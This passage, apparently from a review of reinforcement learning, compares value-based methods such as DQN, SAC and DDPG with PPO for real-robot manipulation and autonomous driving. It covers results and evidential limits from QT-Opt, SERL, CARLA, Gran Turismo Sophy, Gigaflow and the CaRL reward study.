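| Door opening, Gu and colleagues | shaped reward, handle position, sensor on the door | 2.5 hours with two arms | 20 of 20 attempts |
| QT-Opt, Kalashnikov and colleagues | hand-written first policy, automatic success check | about 800 hours | 96 per cent on new objects |
| Walking, Smith and colleagues | narrow joint range, short reward, policy for standing up | 20 minutes | walked on five surfaces |
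| SERL, Luo and colleagues | 20 demonstrations, pretrained vision, force-limiting controller | 20 to 105 minutes | 100 of 100 attempts on three tasks |
| HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues | 20 to 30 demonstrations, usually live corrections, success classifier | 1 to 6 hours | 100 of 100 attempts on 12 tasks |
| Simulation first, As and colleagues | pretrained policy, shaped reward, manual resets | about 10 minutes for the arm | almost perfect at lifting a cube |

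The drop from 800 hours to 20 minutes doesn't measure how much the algorithms improved, because the tasks differed. QT-Opt learned to grasp objects it had never seen after practising with about 1,000 others, while SERL's arm learned to insert one kind of component from starting positions within a ten-centimetre square. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the conditions little in the HIL-SERL experiments and did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings. The robot recovered when they moved the motherboard during insertion and when they forced the grippers open, but they present these as examples without success rates.

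These training times also leave out most of the human work. When researchers at the University of Washington repeated SERL with a peg-insertion task, training took 19 minutes, but setting up the hardware and software took almost three hours. HIL-SERL's figures include resets and pauses but not the time spent collecting demonstrations, and an operator has to watch the robot during training. In the trials by As and colleagues, people reset the robots by hand after every episode.

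### How far one can trust a perfect score

A policy that succeeds in 100 out of 100 attempts probably fails less than 3 per cent of the time. Succeeding in 20 out of 20 is weaker evidence, since a policy that fails on average once in eight attempts would still succeed 20 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time. Both results come from testing one finished policy, so they do not measure how often training produces a policy that good.

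Measuring how reliably training works requires repeating it, which takes a lot of robot time. Smith and colleagues trained their robot four times on flat ground, and it learned to walk every time. If each run had only a 50% chance of working, all four would still succeed one time in 16. With three runs, the usual number in the study by As and colleagues, all would succeed one time in eight. The HIL-SERL results list a single training time for each task.

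The tasks are also short. A grasp in QT-Opt lasted at most 20 decisions. A successful attempt in HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds on average, or about 54 decisions at SERL's rate of ten a second. Park argues that Q-learning fails on tasks with more than roughly 100 meaningful decisions, so these successes do not contradict his argument. For the longest task, assembling a whole shelf, the robot used three separately trained policies with scripted movements between them and succeeded in all ten attempts. Luo and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their method would work on much longer tasks.

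Researchers rarely publish the tasks that a robot failed to learn, so readers cannot tell how many attempts came before each success. Researchers do report some adjustments. Gu and colleagues counted a reach as successful within 5 centimetres of the target in simulation. They relaxed this to 10 centimetres on the real arms after stricter speed limits and more distant targets had lowered the scores. Kalashnikov and colleagues reused data from one experiment in the next, and note that this made controlled comparisons on the real arms harder.

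Real-robot comparisons with on-policy methods are rare as well. The closest in these trials is with DAPG, a policy-gradient method that also learns from demonstrations. In the HIL-SERL experiments, DAPG averaged 33 per cent success on three tasks, compared with 100 per cent for HIL-SERL. But DAPG had 200 demonstrations and no live corrections, and HIL-SERL's own learner averaged only 49 per cent under those conditions.

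## Driving: simulators, racing and the road

Value-based methods have a patchy record at driving, and the teams behind the best-known large projects of 2025 and 2026 chose PPO, even though a car ought to be easier to control than any of the robots in those trials. A car has only two or three controls, so even a fine grid of actions stays small.

### Traffic, rare crashes and long routes

Most of the difficulty in driving comes from the car's surroundings. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced *CARLA*, an open-source simulator of town driving, and described how a driver there has to cope with tens or hundreds of other road users, signs and markings, and rare events such as a child running into the road. The driver's goals also conflict, since a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian may get hit from behind.

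Other drivers' intentions are hidden, which makes training targets noisy. Suppose a car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. Four times out of five, the approaching car turns off, and going is worth 10. Otherwise it carries straight on, and going causes a crash worth −100. Going is worth −12 on average, so the car should wait. But each training target for "go" is either 10 or −100, and the learner needs about 2,000 such junctions to bring the typical error of its average down to 1 point.

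Crashes become rarer as the car improves. At ten decisions a second, a replay buffer of one million steps holds about 28 hours of driving, or 1,400 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour. If the car crashes once every 10,000 kilometres, the buffer will usually contain no crashes, and the critic's estimate of how bad a crash is will depend on data it is no longer trained on.

Trips are also long. A ten-minute trip at ten decisions a second takes 6,000 decisions, but a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of only about ten seconds. Making decisions more often also shrinks the differences in value between steering commands. The reward has to balance progress, comfort and safety, and most of the audited driving rewards did this badly.

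### An early failure without a Q-function

The first reinforcement-learning result in CARLA was poor, but Q-values were not the cause. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used A3C, an on-policy method whose critic, like PPO's, estimates state values instead. They trained it for 10 million steps, about 12 days of non-stop driving, with a reward made of five weighted terms. For comparison, they trained a network to imitate 14 hours of human driving.

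A3C reached its destination in the training town 89 per cent of the time on straight, empty routes, 34 per cent with one turn, 14 per cent on longer routes and 7 per cent with traffic. The imitation-learning network succeeded 95, 89, 86 and 83 per cent of the time on the same tasks. A3C hit pedestrians least often, once every 17.8 kilometres, perhaps because the penalty was large, but it hit a stationary object every 420 metres and strayed into the opposite lane every 180 metres.

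Dosovitskiy and colleagues suspected that A3C drove poorly because of its settings. Researchers often try 50 combinations of settings per game when they tune such methods, but a realistic driving simulator is too slow for that, so the team took its settings from the literature and from maze experiments. The same code did well in a maze with the same amount of training, so a bug is unlikely, but this doesn't show whether driving was too hard for A3C or the settings were wrong.

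### Thirty-seven minutes on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used DDPG to train a policy to drive a real car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The policy received one camera image plus the car's speed and steering angle, and it set a steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over.

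Training took 37 minutes, but the car drove less than 300 metres, about two minutes at its limit of 10 kilometres an hour. Most of the time went on resetting the car and on updating the networks 250 times after each of the 35 episodes. The trained policy then needed one takeover on the route, compared with 11 for a car that drove straight ahead at constant speed. When a second network compressed the camera images first, training took 11 episodes and 15 minutes, and the car finished without a takeover. These are the best runs for each version, and the car was trained and tested on the same road.

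Kendall and colleagues chose DDPG to show that a standard algorithm would work without adaptation to the task. That is nearly true, but they first tuned the learning rates, the number of updates and the rule for ending an episode in their own driving simulator, where they also found that discrete actions made the car jerky. They had to tune the exploration noise with the safety driver's comfort in mind, since stronger noise increases exploration but makes the car's behaviour hard to anticipate.

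The task left out most of what makes driving hard, including traffic and junctions, and with a discount of 0.9 the car looked only about ten decisions ahead. Kendall and colleagues also saw a problem with going further, because takeovers become rare as the car improves, and the reward then gives it less and less to learn from.

### Q-learning in a simulated town

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, trained a descendant of DQN to drive in traffic. The algorithm learns a distribution of returns and gathers experience from several copies of CARLA at once. They chose a value-based method because it needs less data.

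The input caused more trouble than the actions. A traffic light on the far side of an American junction does not show up in the small grey images that DQN uses for Atari, so the network needed four colour frames of 288 by 288 pixels. A buffer of one million steps would then take 210 gigabytes, instead of 6 with the Atari images. The network also had to be much larger, and the reward alone was not enough to train it. Agents trained that way crossed fewer than 10 per cent of the intersections on their test routes.

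Toromanoff and colleagues solved this by first training the visual part of the network on images labelled by the simulator. It learned to predict the state of traffic lights, the position in the lane and which pixels were road, vehicle or pavement. They then froze it and trained only the remaining layers with Q-learning. This let the replay buffer store the compressed features, which take up about a twentieth of the space that the images do. The agent crossed 62 per cent of intersections with the full pretraining and none with random frozen features.

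With only five steering settings, the car swung from side to side and left its lane. Nine were enough, combined with three throttle settings and one for the brake, which makes a list of 36 actions. Averaging the choices of three snapshots from the same training run smoothed the steering further, since the average can fall between two settings. With visual layers trained on more data, the main variations scored as follows, in per cent except for the last column, which gives the average angle between car and road:

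| Version | Intersections crossed | Lights obeyed | Pedestrians avoided | Swing (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 steering settings | 75.8 | 98.3 | 81.6 | 0.84 |
| 9 steering settings | 74.4 | 98.5 | 84.6 | 0.88 |
| No reward for facing along the lane | 64.7 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 1.39 |
| Same target speed everywhere | 50.3 | 31.0 | 42.0 | 1.51 |

The last row shows how much the reward contributed. In the normal version, the simulator calculates the speed a sensible driver would choose, falling to zero at a red light or behind an obstacle, and rewards the car for matching it. Without this speed reward, the agent still lost a point and its episode ended whenever it ran a light or hit someone, but it ran more than two thirds of the lights. So a short list of actions worked well here, provided that the agent's vision system was already trained and the reward already contained the rules for braking.

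It won the camera-only track of the 2019 CARLA challenge. In a later version of the simulator, it succeeded every time in the training town on the four tasks that A3C had mostly failed. After training in three towns, however, it crossed only 58 per cent of intersections in an unseen town with European traffic lights and 36 per cent in one with American lights.

### Choosing a manoeuvre instead of a steering angle

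A finite list of actions can also give smooth steering if each action is a whole movement. In *Motion Primitives as the Action Space of Deep Q-Learning* (2024), Schneider, Pedrosa and colleagues gave DQN a set of precomputed manoeuvres. Each one moves the car smoothly from one combination of speed and steering angle to another, which the car then holds for half a second. The car makes fewer than two decisions a second, so a route takes fewer decisions and each one matters more. The program also rules out manoeuvres that do not fit the current speed, such as accelerating when the car is already at top speed.

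In a simulated street network, the trained agent planned a route in 17.7 milliseconds on average. A conventional search over the same manoeuvres took 0.98 seconds when it succeeded, and it often hit its ten-second limit. The agent reached an easy goal in the centre of the map nearly every time. On a harder goal, it did worse with 19 combinations of speed and angle than with 10, presumably because it had more manoeuvres to choose from.

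Schneider and colleagues found the method very sensitive to its settings. The only reward was 100 points for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent avoided the goal and kept driving, which they attributed to errors in the Q-values. This closely matches the theory of Thrun and Schwartz, who had shown how a small overestimate can have this effect. The agent learned to reach the harder goal only after the team had found good settings on the easier one. The map had no other cars, and the agent would need retraining for a new street layout.

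### Racing against champions

The strongest driving result for a value-based method comes from the video game Gran Turismo. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists car racing with Go, StarCraft II and drone racing as fields where reinforcement learning has beaten human champions. The racing agent was Gran Turismo Sophy, described in *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022). It used a version of SAC whose critics learn a distribution of returns.

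The game runs in real time on PlayStation 4 consoles, so Sophy could not train thousands of times faster than a person. It trained on 10 to 20 consoles, with up to 20 cars on each. Within a day or two it was faster than 95 per cent of the human players in a reference set. It spent about nine more days cutting the last tenths of a second from its lap times, for a total of more than 45,000 hours of driving.

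Most of the reward came from progress along the track. Penalties covered leaving the track, touching walls, sliding the tyres and hitting other cars, and Sophy earned a bonus for overtaking. To keep rare situations in the training data, such as passing in another car's slipstream, the researchers made the agent practise them separately and drew every training batch from several buffers, one for each kind of situation. This directly addresses the problem of the buffer without crashes, but an on-policy method cannot use it in the same way. In July 2021 a team of four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. In October the Sophy team won by 104 to 52.

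Racing suits the method for several reasons. Progress gives a reward at every step, so the agent does not have to propagate value back through a whole race. Sophy steered and set a combined throttle and brake only ten times a second, which kept the differences in value between actions reasonably large. It received exact positions instead of camera images. All the drivers have the same goal, and there are no pedestrians or traffic lights. Above all, Sophy raced in the same game it trained in, so it avoided the gap between simulation and reality that made the small race car overshoot its parking spot. Even so, the method was far from working out of the box, because it needed a tailored reward and staged practice.

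### What researchers use in CARLA

Value-based methods are common in academic work on driving. Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, went through about 100 papers that used CARLA. They call PPO the dominant algorithm, but their own list of key publications gives a different picture:

| Method | Papers listed |
|---|---|
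| DQN and close relatives | 22 |
| PPO | 16 |
| SAC | 13 |
| DDPG | 12 |
| TD3 | 6 |

The methods that learn a Q-function add up to 53 papers, more than three times as many as PPO.

The count doesn't measure how well the methods drove. The papers used different towns, traffic, sensors and rewards, and many supplemented the algorithm with, for example, human demonstrations or the steering angle from a conventional controller. Delavari and colleagues also included only papers published by IEEE and ACM and left out work with several learning cars, which excludes most of the large systems trained with PPO. So the list is a fair guide to what small teams try in a slow simulator, but not to the state of the art.

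A few studies compare the algorithms directly. In one, on merging into traffic, TRPO (an on-policy predecessor of PPO) succeeded 92.9 per cent of the time and beat PPO, DQN and A2C. A single result on one kind of manoeuvre is limited evidence.

### PPO over a billion kilometres

The largest project, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), used Gigaflow, a simulator built by a team at Apple. Unlike the more realistic CARLA, Gigaflow draws no images and represents the world as lanes, vehicles and stop lines. One machine with eight graphics processors runs 38,400 copies at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days and costs under $8,000, based on the paper's stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometres.

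Training uses self-play, in which copies of the same network control every road user, so the traffic improves as the network does. Each copy receives its own reward weights and vehicle type as inputs, so some drive cautiously, others are likely to run lights, and a few will drive against the flow. No copy can see another's goal or reward weights, so the network has to learn to drive without assuming that others will behave as it would.

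The run covers more than a trillion steps and 9,500 years of driving, or about 0.3 seconds a step, so decisions are much further apart than on a walking robot. Even so, most of the data is uneventful. On a clear road the critic predicts the return almost perfectly, so the advantage of any action is near zero and PPO learns almost nothing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard up to 80 per cent of the samples, those with the smallest advantages. They adapted the idea from prioritised replay, which value-based methods use to pick the most informative experiences from a buffer.

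Without further training, the same network beat the best specialised systems on the outside benchmarks CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. The last two build their scenes from recordings of real traffic. In its own simulator, the network drove 3 million kilometres between incidents.

Similar projects also usually use PPO. GPUDrive, another simulator that runs many scenes in parallel, pairs self-play with PPO as Gigaflow does, according to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Pictura* (2026) does the same with a simulator that renders each driver's own view of the road.

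### One reward, two batch sizes

PPO can also fail badly at driving. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) changed the training settings of Roach, a well-known PPO driver for CARLA. They measured its driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed with deductions for infractions. Roach's published settings reuse each batch of data for 960 updates, which only works with a very small learning rate. Raising the learning rate alone to the usual value for Atari games cut the score from 22 to 2. Adopting all the Atari settings instead raised the score from 22 to 33 and cut training from 32 hours to 22.

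Roach's reward resembles that of Toromanoff and colleagues: it pays the car for matching a speed, position and direction that hand-written rules calculate. Because a car standing at a red light has the ideal speed of zero, the policy sometimes learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Jaeger and colleagues replaced all of this with

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

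Here *RC* is the percentage of the route covered in that step, and each *p* is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward when the car commits a lesser fault such as speeding. Colliding or running a red light ends the episode and subtracts *T* = 1 point from the reward.

Then they changed the mini-batch, the number of samples behind each update. These are the driving scores, averaged over five training runs:

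| Reward | 256 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion only | 21 | 38 |

The shaped reward worked better with small batches, but with larger ones it produced a policy that left the car standing still on many routes, in a good position and facing the right way. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that large batches remove the random variation that helps a policy escape from such traps. Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. With the simple reward, the team increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps, and the score rose from 31 to 64. Under the same conditions, Roach scored 22 and a planner that learns a model of the world scored 7. A rule-based planner with inside information about the test scenarios scored 73.

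The new reward still fails the audit's test, which compares a crash with a parked car. Without discounting, a car that crashes halfway earns about 49 points and one that never moves earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues kept *T* small so that a beginner would not learn to stay parked. They designed the reward to match the benchmark's score, and it does that well.

### Better learning or cheaper driving?

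PPO's success in these projects owes a lot to how quickly they could generate data. Gigaflow produces about 1.2 million steps a second, so in about seven minutes it gathers as much driving as Sophy did in all its training. It would also refill a replay buffer of one million steps in less than a second, so reusing old experience would help little. Jaeger and colleagues' reproduction of Roach collected fewer than 100 steps a second in CARLA. At that speed, reusing data is valuable, which may be why so many of the surveyed CARLA papers use DQN, SAC or DDPG.

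Self-play is another reason to prefer fresh data, because the other drivers in a stored experience are older copies of the network. A merge that worked last week because everyone gave way may end in a collision now, and a critic trained on the old record would then learn the wrong value. The problem is smaller when the data in the buffer is only a second old.

This evidence doesn't show that PPO learns better from the same experience. Jaeger and colleagues chose it for its stable convergence and high final performance, and compared it with other planners, not with SAC or TD3 in the same setup. Toromanoff and colleagues left the comparison with policy-based methods to future work. On walking robots, value-based methods caught up with PPO in parallel simulation once researchers had fixed their problems, and the same could happen in driving. Testing this would have a modest cost by industrial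 standards, but it would need a team that wants value-based learning to succeed.

There is also evidence that SAC can improve on recorded human driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo and Google combined SAC with imitation learning and trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. In the hardest simulated scenes, this policy failed over 38 per cent less often than one trained by imitation alone.

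### How far a simulator score reaches

Closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next, are much more informative than checking whether a network predicts what a human driver did, but they still reveal little about crash rates. Waymax scenes are less than 100 metres long, so the 44,097 scenes that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran cover at most about 4,400 kilometres. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that people in the United States drive about 800,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, and about 24,800 per crash in San Francisco, where crashes are counted differently and conditions differ. A car would have to drive 2.4 million kilometres without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes less than once per 800,000 kilometres.

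Some of the collisions in these tests are also artefacts. Gigaflow's driver had 187 collisions in Waymax. By the team's own analysis, 42 per cent began with the vehicles already overlapping, 56 per cent were caused by simulated cars, for example by swerving into it, and only five collisions were avoidable. The driver is good enough that the benchmark can measure almost no further improvement. The benchmarks also define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as a collision, while nuPlan does not penalise it.

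Gigaflow was tested for longer and drove 3 million kilometres between incidents, but in traffic made up of copies of the same network. Copies can develop habits that work among themselves but that no human driver would expect. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for driving like a model of human drivers. Gigaflow's result is also hard to repeat. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), an attempt to apply the approach with the aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu produced models that did not match Gigaflow's performance.

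Companies that bring self-play to real vehicles do not rely on the learned policy alone. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says its planner proposes several paths and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one.
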